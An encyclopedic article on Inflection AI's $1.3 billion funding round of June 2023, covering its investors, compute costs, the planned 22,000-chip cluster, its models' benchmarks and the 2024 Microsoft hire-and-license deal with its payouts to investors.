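# Inflection AI's $1.3 billion funding round of June 2023

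## Inflection and the cost of large models before the round

Inflection AI is an American artificial intelligence company known for its chatbot Pi. On 29 June 2023, when it had about 35 employees and its only product was free, it announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt. Nine months later Microsoft hired almost the whole team. The round is an example of an arrangement now common in the industry, in which companies that sell chips and data-centre time also own part of their customers.

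### Founders and legal form

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision on the later deal with Microsoft. Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Konrad reported in Forbes, in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, that Suleyman stepped away in 2019 amid accusations of bullying and then worked on AI products and policy at Google for two years. Simonyan, the chief scientist, had led DeepMind's work on scaling up deep learning. Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016, and had sat for years on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

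Suleyman's founding announcement, which Greylock published, described Inflection as a consumer products company "incubated at Greylock", the Silicon Valley venture capital firm where he and Hoffman were both partners. Both men kept their posts at the firm, and by May 2023 Hoffman was spending about one day a week on Inflection. Greylock also invested in the company but would not tell CNBC how much. A May 2022 CNBC story on NBC Connecticut listed a research engineering manager from Meta, two researchers from Google Brain and a Google product manager among the first recruits.

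The founders set Inflection up as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its activities and a stated public purpose. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) described that purpose as using AI to improve human well-being and productivity, and conceded that the form does not fix all the limitations of ordinary corporations.

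### What a chatbot company pays for

Pi runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Inflection trained its own instead of paying another developer for access to one, because it believed that the first, general stage of training matters as much to quality and safety as the later fine-tuning. According to the CMA, computing is among the most significant costs of developing such models.

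The usual measure of the work is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

The number of chips a developer can secure, and for how long, limits the training compute it can reach. In a hypothetical run, 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost $48 million. Buying the chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $300 million before training began.

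After training, a model still needs computing for every reply, and a larger model needs more of it per reply. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent and a million people each send ten messages a day, the bill is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, and it grows in proportion to the number of users. A company can offset this cost by charging for its chatbot, but Inflection did not charge for Pi, so its costs would have risen with Pi's popularity.

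Skilled staff were the other large expense. When Inflection's first funding became public in May 2022, CNBC expected much of it to go on high salaries for AI experts. But a year later, in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*, Shin and Kahn (2023) attributed the size of the new round partly to investors' enthusiasm and partly to the cost of training models on specialised chips in large data centres.

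### How a funding round works

A private company raises money on this scale through a funding round, a sale of new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. If a start-up with 80 million shares sells 20 million new ones at $5 each, it raises $100 million. The price also implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. The pre-money valuation excludes the new money, so it is 80 million shares at $5, or $400 million. The post-money valuation includes it and comes to $500 million, of which the new investors hold a fifth. The distinction matters when a news report gives a single figure, because if $400 million were the post-money valuation, the $100 million would have bought a quarter of the company.

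A cloud provider may make part of its investment in cloud credit, a prepaid right to use its computers. If a start-up raises $100 million and $30 million of that is credit, it has $70 million in cash for salaries and everything else, and it can spend the $30 million only in the investor's data centres.

A strategic investor also sells to, buys from or competes with the company it funds. If a chipmaker buys $20 million of a start-up's shares and the start-up then orders $50 million of its chips, the chipmaker earns its margin on the order even if the shares become worthless. A pension fund with the same stake profits only if the shares gain value. Cloud companies have often been strategic investors. The US competition regulator, the FTC, studied Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with AI developers and noted that all three also build their own AI models.

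### From the first round to Pi

Inflection raised $225 million in its first round in early 2022. The round became public that May through a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the valuation was undisclosed and it was unclear who had invested. The company named the investors only when it announced the later round (Inflection AI, 2023). They included Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt, former Meta chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer, the musician will.i.am, and the investment firms Horizons Ventures and Dragoneer. Demis Hassabis, who ran the competing laboratory DeepMind, also invested.

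Four of the five investors that led the June 2023 round had backed Inflection from the start, and Nvidia was the only new one. Microsoft, a strategic investor from the outset, was building AI products of its own, and by the spring of 2023 Inflection was using its cloud service, Azure. The company called the $225 million a "seed round", the usual name for a start-up's small first raise. Konrad thought the amount was far too large for the term, but added that anyone training large language models had come to need rounds of that size, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $1 billion.

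On 3 March 2023, about a year after Inflection's first round, the Financial Times reported that the company was seeking between $500 million and $675 million in a new one. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Inflection in talks to raise up to $675M* (2023) relayed the report and noted that the company had no product on the market and a one-page website. Suleyman neither confirmed nor denied the talks, saying that if Inflection decided to raise money, it would raise "the right amount of capital". In June the company announced $1.3 billion, almost twice the top of the reported range.

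Pi, which Inflection released on 2 May 2023, did not make bookings or purchases, although the Financial Times had also heard that the coming chatbot would. It talked with users, mostly by asking them questions, and offered support and informal advice. It did not write code or school essays, and Suleyman advertised these limits. "There are many things it won't do," he told Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, arguing that a narrower system was likely to be a little safer. Inflection trained Pi to keep its replies short, partly so that it was less likely to stray. On a podcast that Greylock published that month, Suleyman explained that the company shaped Pi's behaviour by giving the model side-by-side examples of better and worse responses, tens of thousands and in some cases millions. Pi declined romantic conversation and referred users who seemed at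 risk to professional help.

Pi also remembered up to 100 turns of conversation with a logged-in user across the web, a phone app and several messaging services, which ChatGPT did not do at the time. Its accuracy was weaker. After Konrad's article appeared, Pi told two Forbes reporters that Konrad was also John Carreyrou, a different journalist.

It was unclear how Pi would earn money. Suleyman told Kahn that Inflection would probably sell a subscription later, because a company whose users pay has less reason to sell their data or attention. Forbes asked how and when the company would charge and got no answer. Kahn doubted whether sympathetic, slightly dull conversation could draw people away from chatbots that did more. There was little evidence either way when Inflection went to investors, since Pi had been public for only eight weeks by the time the round was announced.

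### Inflection-1 against its rivals in June 2023

Investors had somewhat firmer evidence about the technology. On 22 June 2023, a week before the funding announcement, Inflection published test results for the model behind Pi in a technical memo, *Inflection-1* (2023). The company had trained the model on thousands of H100s, then Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. The memo sorted models into two classes by training compute, with the dividing line at Google's PaLM-540B, which had used roughly ten times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3. Inflection-1 fell in the lower class. Models of that size are usually faster to serve, an advantage for a free product.

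The table shows Inflection's figures for Inflection-1 beside those it took from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. All are percentages and describe the state of the field in mid-2023.

| Test | Subject | Inflection-1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 fields | 72.7 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | 62.9 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 85.8 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
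| WinoGrande | Common sense | 83.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 35.4 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT, so a company little more than a year old had roughly matched the most widely known chatbot of the day. Inflection-1's lead was small on some tests, and it was well behind on code; the company replied that its products did not need advanced coding. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-3.5's training compute, so Inflection guessed that the model belonged in the lower compute class. The scores are for Inflection-1 before fine-tuning, so they do not directly measure Pi's performance. GPT-4's score of 92.0 on GSM8K is also less reliable than it looks, because its training data included part of that benchmark's training set.

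Inflection AI's model still scored almost 14 points below GPT-4 on MMLU. Under the memo's scheme, GPT-4 belonged to the higher compute class. Inflection AI promised results from its own model in that class, and a week later it announced a 22,000-chip cluster in a bid to compete there.

### Other large raises of early 2023

Inflection was seeking money in the same months as most of its rivals. The largest deal was Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, although its size was never officially disclosed. OpenAI (2023) called it a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment", and the $10 billion figure came from an unnamed person familiar with the talks, quoted by Fortune (2023). According to SiliconANGLE, billions of dollars of the investment took the form of Azure infrastructure, as in the cloud-credit example above but on a far larger scale.

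Google invested in Anthropic, another developer of large models, and invested again in a later round led by the venture firm Spark Capital. Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023) dates that round to 23 May. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses, announced investment from Nvidia and the cloud provider Oracle (Cohere, 2023). Its vice-president of marketing told Hemmadi that the round was all equity and all new money for the company (*Cohere raises US$270M Series C led by Inovia*, 2023).

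Character.AI was the company most similar to Inflection. It also made a chatbot for conversation, but its users talked with invented or famous characters. SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023) reported that the company reached a $1 billion valuation. It had no revenue at the time, according to TheWrap. Its lead investor was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm rather than a supplier of computing.

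| Date in 2023 | Developer | Amount | Investors include | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | OpenAI | $10 billion over several years (reported) | Microsoft | Fortune |
| By 3 March | Anthropic | $300 million | Google | SiliconANGLE |
| 23 March | Character.AI | $150 million | Andreessen Horowitz | SiliconANGLE |
| 23 May | Anthropic | $450 million | Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce Ventures | Gunderson Dettmer |
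| 8 June | Cohere | $270 million | Inovia Capital, Nvidia, Oracle | Cohere |

Without Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI, these raises add up to $1.17 billion, less than Inflection alone announced at the end of June.

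## The June 2023 round, its terms and its stated uses

### Amount, valuation and form of payment

On 29 June 2023, Inflection AI announced a $1.3 billion round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and Nvidia. With the $225 million from 2022, the company had raised $1.525 billion in total. It did not publish a valuation or say how much each investor had put in.

The $4 billion valuation came from anonymous sources. Nishant and Hu reported it for Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter who also said the investment was a mix of cash and cloud credit. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* (2023) and a TechCrunch article reposted by OODA Loop each cited an anonymous person for the same figure. Reuters, Bloomberg and TechCrunch may all have spoken to the same person. Nine months later, Fortune's *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms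 race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (2024) still attributed the figure to a person familiar with the matter.

It is unclear from these reports whether the $4 billion included the new money. The two readings give different stakes for the investors:

- post-money: $1.3 billion ÷ $4 billion = 32.5%
- pre-money: $1.3 billion ÷ ($4 billion + $1.3 billion) = about 24.5%

If the $4 billion valuation was post-money, meaning it included the $1.3 billion raised, the investors valued the existing company at $2.7 billion and bought about a third of the company. If it was pre-money, they valued the existing company at the full $4 billion and bought about a quarter. VentureBeat wrote that the round "brings its valuation to $4 billion", which suggests a post-money figure, but journalists often use such phrases loosely.

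Inflection never disclosed the split between cash and cloud credit. The Information provided some indirect evidence in March 2024, reporting that Microsoft had invested in both of Inflection's rounds but that the "vast majority" of the funding came from others. Siegler quotes the passage in *This is Expensive Coffee*. If Microsoft was the only investor to pay in credit, the credit was a small part of the total. For example, if Microsoft supplied a fifth of the round, all in credit, Inflection received $260 million in credit and $1.04 billion in cash.

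But other investors may also have paid in kind. A few days before The Information's report, Siegler guessed that much of Inflection's money came from Microsoft as cloud credit, and that Nvidia had perhaps made a similar arrangement for chips. The report contradicts his guess about Microsoft's share and leaves open how Nvidia paid. Microsoft also gave Inflection a line of credit, according to the CMA. A line of credit is an agreement to lend up to a set amount, so it would not normally count towards a funding round.

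### The investors' other interests

Microsoft was backing two competitors, OpenAI and Inflection. The CMA found that Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft also used OpenAI's models in its own products, including Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot), a free chatbot like Pi. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*, Microsoft was Inflection's cloud provider too. It could therefore earn money from Inflection's computing even if Pi lost to ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) mentioned Inflection in a passage about the AI supercomputer that Microsoft had first built four years earlier and that OpenAI was using.

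Nvidia had a more direct interest, because Inflection intended to spend most of the money on computing that used Nvidia's chips. Siegler estimated that 22,000 H100s would cost $660 million, or about half of the round, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The size of Nvidia's investment is unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether its sales to the project exceeded what it paid for its shares. Critics later used the term "circular financing" for this pattern, in which a supplier invests in a company that buys its products.

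Hoffman was on several sides of the transaction. He had co-founded Inflection, sat on its board, was a partner at its early investor Greylock and had been a director of Microsoft since 2017. In its 2023 proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before their annual meeting, Microsoft classed him as an independent director. Microsoft's rules require the board's audit committee to review any transaction above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Microsoft reported that its ordinary dealings with directors' companies had not required the committee's approval in fiscal 2023, which ended one day after Inflection's announcement. The passage does not mention Inflection, and it is unclear whether Microsoft's investment had closed by the end of that fiscal year.

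A year later, Microsoft disclosed that Greylock and Reprogrammed Interchange, an investment company linked to Hoffman, had each held less than 10% of Inflection in March 2024. Hoffman therefore had a financial interest in the start-up through both shareholders.

Gates and Schmidt had no comparable business supplying Inflection, but Gates had co-founded Microsoft and Schmidt had run Google, and both companies competed with it. Gates had also argued for the kind of product Inflection wanted to build. At a talk in San Francisco in May 2023, which Shin and Kahn quoted, he predicted that people with a personal AI agent would stop visiting search engines and Amazon.

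### Suleyman's claim of independence

Suleyman denied that these ties gave the investors any hold over the company. He called the deal "a very traditional round" (DailyAI, *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot*, 2023). He said that no intellectual property had changed hands and that Inflection remained free to do business with any partner it chose.

The choice of supplier for the new cluster gives this some support. Inflection was building it with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and competes with Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

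But Inflection could still depend on its investors even if its contracts with them contained no restrictions. It needed Nvidia's chips when they were scarce, and any cloud credits would have tied the company to the provider that issued them. Suleyman called Microsoft "our anchor". The contracts are not public, so his word is the main evidence that they contained no restrictions.

### The 22,000-chip cluster

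On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told an audience at the Collision technology conference that Inflection would build a cluster of around 22,000 H100s. Nishant and Hu reported that most of the money would go on computing power for a more capable foundation model. The rest of the stated plan was to keep developing Pi. According to an EE Times article reposted on the blog *Billions and Billions Of Dollars* (2023), Inflection meant to offer Pi directly to consumers and to other companies through an API, which would let their software use it.

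The announcement does not make clear who would own the chips. *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers work on AI risk, suggested that CoreWeave owned at least some of them and that Inflection was one of its main clients. If Inflection rented all 22,000 chips at the assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour, it would spend about $385 million a year. The whole round would then cover a little over three years of use, with nothing left for salaries. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read account of that summer's chip shortage, gives another estimate of the project's size, predicting that Suleyman would soon have $1 billion of chips online.

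Inflection called this the largest AI cluster in the world. Meta had announced one with 16,000 chips in May, but OpenAI had not disclosed the size of its own, as Silicon UK pointed out, so Inflection could compare its cluster only with those whose sizes were public. The claim also referred to the planned cluster, most of which was not yet running. Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023), published two days before the funding news, reported just over 3,500 chips in operation, about 16% of the target.

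The announced speed was 22 exaFLOPS "in the 16-bit precision mode", or 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. This is a theoretical maximum that real training runs don't reach, because chips sit idle part of the time until data arrives from memory or from other chips.

Inflection also estimated that the cluster would rank second on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The two figures use different arithmetic. The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Scientific simulations need that precision because small rounding errors accumulate. AI training can use 16-bit numbers, which carry only two or three digits, and a chip can process far more of them per second.

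Frontier, the machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that led the June 2023 list, reached about 1.2 exaFLOPS on the 64-bit test. Inflection's 22 exaFLOPS was not a 64-bit figure, so it does not mean that the new cluster was 18 times as fast. An H100 performs at most about 67 × 10¹² 64-bit operations per second, so 22,000 of them would peak at about 1.5 exaFLOPS and score lower on the test. Second place was therefore plausible only on the 64-bit figures, which Inflection left out.

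Inflection had tested the existing part of the cluster on MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how quickly a system completes standard AI tasks. In a joint entry with Nvidia and CoreWeave, 3,584 of the H100s finished the language-model training task in 11 minutes, the fastest result at the time.

The task used GPT-3 as its model but covered only a small part of GPT-3's training. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that it used 0.4% of the benchmark's dataset. This is consistent with the chips' capacity, since even at their theoretical maximum, 3,584 chips perform about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations in 11 minutes, less than a hundredth of the roughly 3 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The result is good evidence that Inflection and its partners could make thousands of chips work together, but weaker evidence about a cluster six times as large, which needs more communication between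 chips and has more hardware that can fail.

### Three times GPT-4, or ten

At Collision, Suleyman described the planned cluster as "approximately three times more compute than what was used to train all of GPT4". Taken literally, this compares the cluster's speed with the total compute used to train GPT-4, so the comparison holds only if the cluster runs for a particular length of time. A commenter on the LessWrong post likened the mistake to confusing watts with watt-hours.

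The claim is testable with an assumed length of 90 days and an assumed utilisation of 40%, meaning that the chips sustain 40% of their theoretical speed:

22 × 10¹⁸ operations per second × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. When Inflection made another comparison with it the following year, Willison (2024) remarked in *Inflection-2.5* that he had not known the figure was public. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (table *Compute-intensive models*). On that estimate, the 90-day run would use 3.3 times GPT-4's compute, close to Suleyman's figure. If GPT-4 used 50% more than that estimate, the ratio falls to about 2.2. Suleyman's claim was therefore reasonable for a training run of about three months.

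At the same event, he made the larger claim that the cluster would allow Inflection to train models "at least an order of magnitude larger" than GPT-4, meaning at least ten times larger, Shin and Kahn reported. The table shows how long the full cluster would need for different multiples of GPT-4's training compute, assuming the same 40% utilisation and Epoch AI's estimate.

| Multiple of GPT-4's training compute | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 22,000 H100s |
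|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 28 days |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 83 days |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 276 days |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 years |

If "larger" meant ten times the training compute, the run would have taken about nine months. That was possible, but it would have occupied chips that Inflection had announced it would also use for deployment, which included answering Pi's users. The new model would also have reached the market late, as rivals were releasing improved models every few months.

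"Larger" could also refer to a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with ten times the parameters and the same text needs about ten times the compute. But developers had learned by 2023 that larger models make better use of their parameters when trained on more text. Increasing both tenfold would take about a hundred times the compute, or more than seven years on this cluster. To train a model with ten times GPT-4's parameters much sooner, Inflection would have had to use less text per parameter or a design that activates only some of the parameters at a time.

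Inflection could have attempted a model in GPT-4's compute class with the 3,584 chips already in place. At the same utilisation, each attempt would have taken about 170 days to match GPT-4's estimated training compute.

### Staff

The round came to some $37 million for each of Inflection's roughly 35 employees. The announcement names the companies Inflection's experts had come from, including DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Meta, but gives no hiring target or salary budget. Silicon UK reported that the company planned to "expand rapidly", but gave no headcount. In the remarks that Reuters, Fortune and DailyAI quoted that week, Suleyman talked about chips and the product but not recruitment.

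The Information put Inflection's staff at 70 by March 2024, twice as many as nine months earlier. Even at a generous assumed cost of $1 million per person, they would cost $70 million a year, less than a fifth of the estimated rent for the cluster. Inflection's plan therefore required far more money for computing than for staff.

### Reactions in the summer of 2023

The size of the round struck the press more than the product did. Bloomberg called it remarkable "even in an era of investor obsession with AI startups". VentureBeat reported talk of a bubble and quoted Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures: "AI is making the crypto bubble look like child's play." EE Times headlined its article "The Cost of Compute: Billion-Dollar Chatbots". The blogger who reposted the article had lost interest in Inflection on seeing Hoffman's name. Carter was speaking about AI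 in general, and neither he nor the blogger examined whether Inflection's plan could earn back its costs.

Readers concerned with AI safety paid little attention to the round at first. *Inflection AI announces $1.3 billion of funding led by current investors* (2023), a LessWrong post sharing the announcement, drew no comments. By mid-August, *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* had argued on the same forum that people should regard Inflection as a frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, because of its computing power, money and plans to train larger models. Anthropic was the closest match on funding, as it had raised $1.3 billion by May 2023 and was valued at $4.1 billion.

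The author worried most that a company of this size seemed to put less effort into safety than its rivals. Inflection's safety page did not mention catastrophic or existential risks, and none of the roughly 40 employees on LinkedIn described their work as AI safety. The author guessed that fewer than five people worked on it, but acknowledged that LinkedIn is weak evidence, since safety researchers may call themselves technical staff or have no profile. The safety page is better evidence of the company's public priorities, although it does not show what precautions the staff took when training models.

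Some commenters doubted that Inflection was among the top AI labs. One distrusted Suleyman's forecasts and thought the short Inflection-1 memo offered little beyond benchmark charts. Another complained that Suleyman spent his interviews promoting the size of future models and praising his financial backers, mainly Nvidia. The author's estimates of the existing cluster's speed varied by about a factor of a hundred, partly because the post overstated the speed of an H100 roughly tenfold, an error another commenter corrected. In April 2024, after most of the team had left for Microsoft, the author added a note retracting the prediction that Inflection would become a major laboratory.

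## What the money bought and how it was returned

### Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5

Inflection trained two new models between the June 2023 round and the deal with Microsoft, and both used far less computing than Suleyman had talked about in June. The company finished the first in November 2023, using 5,000 H100s and about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023). That is roughly half Epoch AI's estimate of the FLOP used to train GPT-4.

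A run of that size would take 5,000 chips about 58 days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. Inflection trained partly with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the real run may have been shorter. At $2 per chip per hour, 58 days would cost about $14 million, or 1% of the round. This excludes the cost of experiments, fine-tuning and generating Pi's replies.

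Inflection called the model the second most capable in the world. On MMLU, a test of exam questions, only GPT-4 beat it. It outscored Claude 2 even though Anthropic let its model reason step by step before answering and Inflection did not. It also beat Google's PaLM 2 Large, which was trained with a similar amount of compute, on most tests. On HellaSwag it scored 89.0, up from 85.8 for Inflection-1. GPT-4 scored 95.3, but OpenAI used a private set of questions, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

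Inflection-2.5 followed on 7 March 2024. Inflection AI reported that the model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Inflection-1 had reached about 72% of GPT-4's performance with 4% of the compute. Suleyman went further in Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024), where he described Inflection as "neck and neck" with GPT-4 on every major measure of quality.

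GPT-4 was a year old by then, and Inflection had chosen the tests that went into the average. Inflection-2.5 also doesn't seem to have needed a larger cluster. It used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate. That is slightly less than Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, so the improvement probably came from better data and methods. One reading of the goal that Fortune (2023) had quoted in June was a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, which would have needed 25 times as much as Inflection-2.5.

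Inflection also published user numbers for the first time. Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users, an average conversation lasted 33 minutes, and about 60% of each week's users came back the following week. OpenAI had announced 100 million weekly users the previous November.

Suleyman told Axios that Pi's user base had been growing by around 10% a week for two months, which would have more than doubled it. The CMA found that UK visits to Pi's site barely rose between January and April 2024, while many competing chatbots gained a lot of traffic. Those visits exclude the phone app and other countries, so Suleyman's figure could still be right. But the CMA also collected monthly user numbers, including global ones, and concluded that Pi was not gaining on its rivals.

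### How much of the cluster existed

The most H100s Inflection is known to have used at once is 5,000, less than a quarter of the 22,000 it had announced. It had reported just over 3,500 in June 2023. In the November post, the company was still "looking forward to training even larger models on the full capacity" of the cluster. The true total may have been higher, since Inflection was also switching to H100s to generate Pi's replies, but it never published a later count.

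The CMA found that Microsoft acquired "compute clusters" as part of the March 2024 deal, but its published decision omits the details of these and of the initial cluster as redacted. Microsoft may therefore have taken over some of the capacity that Inflection had planned to use, but the number of chips is unknown.

After most of its staff left, Inflection had more computing capacity than it needed. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that the company was trying to offload some of it and was seeking a partial refund from CoreWeave. The request suggests Inflection had paid CoreWeave in advance. Whether CoreWeave returned any money is not public.

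### Safety commitments and plans for scaling

While building the cluster, Inflection made several public promises about safety. In July 2023 it joined the White House's voluntary commitments for AI companies, and it later said it was the first to sign. Its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), adopted on 30 October, set out a phased approach to scaling, with evaluations before a model's release and monitoring afterwards. Three days later Inflection was one of ten companies named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on cooperation between governments and developers.

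These steps partly answer the complaint in *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* that the company put little effort into safety. But they are commitments, and give little indication of how much safety work Inflection did. The Inflection-2 post mentioned a safety team that rigorously evaluated the models, but gave neither the team's size nor any evaluation results.

On a podcast in September 2023, Suleyman predicted that Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the most advanced ones of the day within 18 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations. If he meant 100 times GPT-4's training compute, finishing in 18 months would have required about 110,000 H100s running continuously, five times as many as in the planned cluster.

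He also thought capable systems were close. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, brought up his published view that within two years a model might plausibly run an online business by itself and turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months.

### The need for another $2 billion

By the autumn of 2023, Hoffman and Suleyman were already discussing the company's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025). Gary Rivlin, a journalist who followed Inflection for a book, writes in *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond* that by early 2024 the founders had realised they needed another $2 billion for the next 12 months alone, and perhaps $4 billion or $6 billion after that. Microsoft, Google and Meta could pay such sums out of their own reserves.

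Pi could not have covered the cost. To bring in $2 billion a year at a hypothetical price of $20 a month, Inflection would have needed 8.3 million subscribers, more than Pi's monthly audience. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to fund Inflection's models because Pi had so few users. Suleyman told Bloomberg in March 2024 that the company had not found an effective business model.

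The CMA's account of Inflection's other difficulties is almost entirely redacted, but one unredacted passage refers to challenges in bringing Pi to the standard needed to keep competing with the leading models. This is in some tension with Suleyman's "neck and neck" claim, although keeping up with rivals' next models would have been harder than approaching GPT-4.

### The March 2024 deal

Microsoft and Inflection made what became known as a hire-and-license deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The CMA's footnotes cite a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024, so Inflection was already negotiating its team's departure when it launched Inflection-2.5 six days later. Microsoft's board papers on the deal date from 12 March, and the public announcement came on 19 March.

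First, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft made its job offers only after it had this agreement. It paid about $30 million for the waiver according to Bloomberg's source, or $33 million according to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*.

Microsoft then made individual offers to the staff, none of which depended on a minimum number of colleagues accepting. Most of the 70 accepted, and a few stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Suleyman became chief executive of a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

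The largest payment was $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to keep its technology and license it to others. The Information reported that the licence would allow Microsoft to sell Inflection's models on Azure, but Microsoft told the CMA that its reason was to let the former employees use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. Siegler quotes a passage from The Information in which a source at Microsoft likewise said the company wanted protection from Inflection's investors even if it never used the software. Microsoft was therefore paying partly for the freedom to employ the team.

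Microsoft also renegotiated Inflection's line of credit, which The Information reported as $140 million. The CMA found that the new terms removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money and raised the amount available. Inflection could use the credit to run its business and pay for Microsoft's services. Under a separate agreement, Microsoft lent some of the departed engineers back to Inflection to provide technical support during the transition.

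Fast Company's source put the total cost to Microsoft at more than $1 billion, including pay. Suleyman's package had Microsoft shares that vest over ten years, and its size depended partly on his stake in Inflection.

### The payout to investors

Inflection told its investors that they would recover all of their money and more through the licensing agreement, according to The Information. The promised return depended on the round:

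| Round | Invested | Promised multiple | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | $225 million | 1.5 | $337.5 million |
| June 2023 | $1,300 million | 1.1 | $1,430 million |
| Total | $1,525 million | | $1,767.5 million |

Microsoft's $650 million covers little more than a third of this total. If Inflection repaid everyone in full, it had to find about $1.12 billion elsewhere.

Unspent cash could account for most of the gap. According to The Information, Inflection probably hadn't spent much of the money it had raised. For unspent cash to cover the whole gap, the company could have spent no more than about $410 million in its first two years. If it had used up the whole first round by June 2023, it could have spent about $180 million more over the next nine months. That would have been enough to rent 5,000 H100s at $2 per hour, for about $66 million, and to employ 70 people at a generous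 $1 million a year each, for another $53 million. It would not have been enough to rent all 22,000 chips, which would have cost about $290 million over the same period. Full repayment in cash is therefore plausible only if most of the cluster was never running or if Inflection recovered what it had paid for the cluster.

Cloud credit would reduce the cash needed. If Microsoft had supplied a fifth of the June round in credit, as in the earlier example, and Inflection had used none of it, Microsoft could have cancelled the credit and taken no payout. The cash needed would then fall by $286 million to about $1.48 billion, still more than twice what Microsoft paid.

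Some shareholders may also have received nothing at the time, for example because they kept their shares. *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, by Hu and Varghese, mentions only Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors" as recipients of the licence fee, at 1.5 times their investment.

An internal document that Fast Company saw shows that Inflection expected to pay $380 million to buy back shares at $1.50 for every dollar of equity. That corresponds to about $253 million of original investment, close to the $225 million of the first round and far below the $1.525 billion raised in total. Most likely, the $380 million was mainly for the first-round investors and came out of Microsoft's payment. That would leave about $270 million of the payment towards the $1.43 billion promised to the June 2023 investors, with the rest coming from unspent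 cash and cancelled credit. The published reports describe promises and plans, but none confirms what each investor was eventually paid.

For the June investors, a return of 1.1 times over nine months works out as:

1.1^(12/9) − 1 ≈ 13.5% a year

This return assumes the June 2023 investors got their money in March 2024. If Inflection paid them a year later, the return falls to about 5.6% a year, roughly what short-term US government debt yielded in 2023. The first-round investors did better, earning about 22% a year over two years. Neither return is large for the risk of backing a new company, since venture investors rely on a few very large gains to cover their losses.

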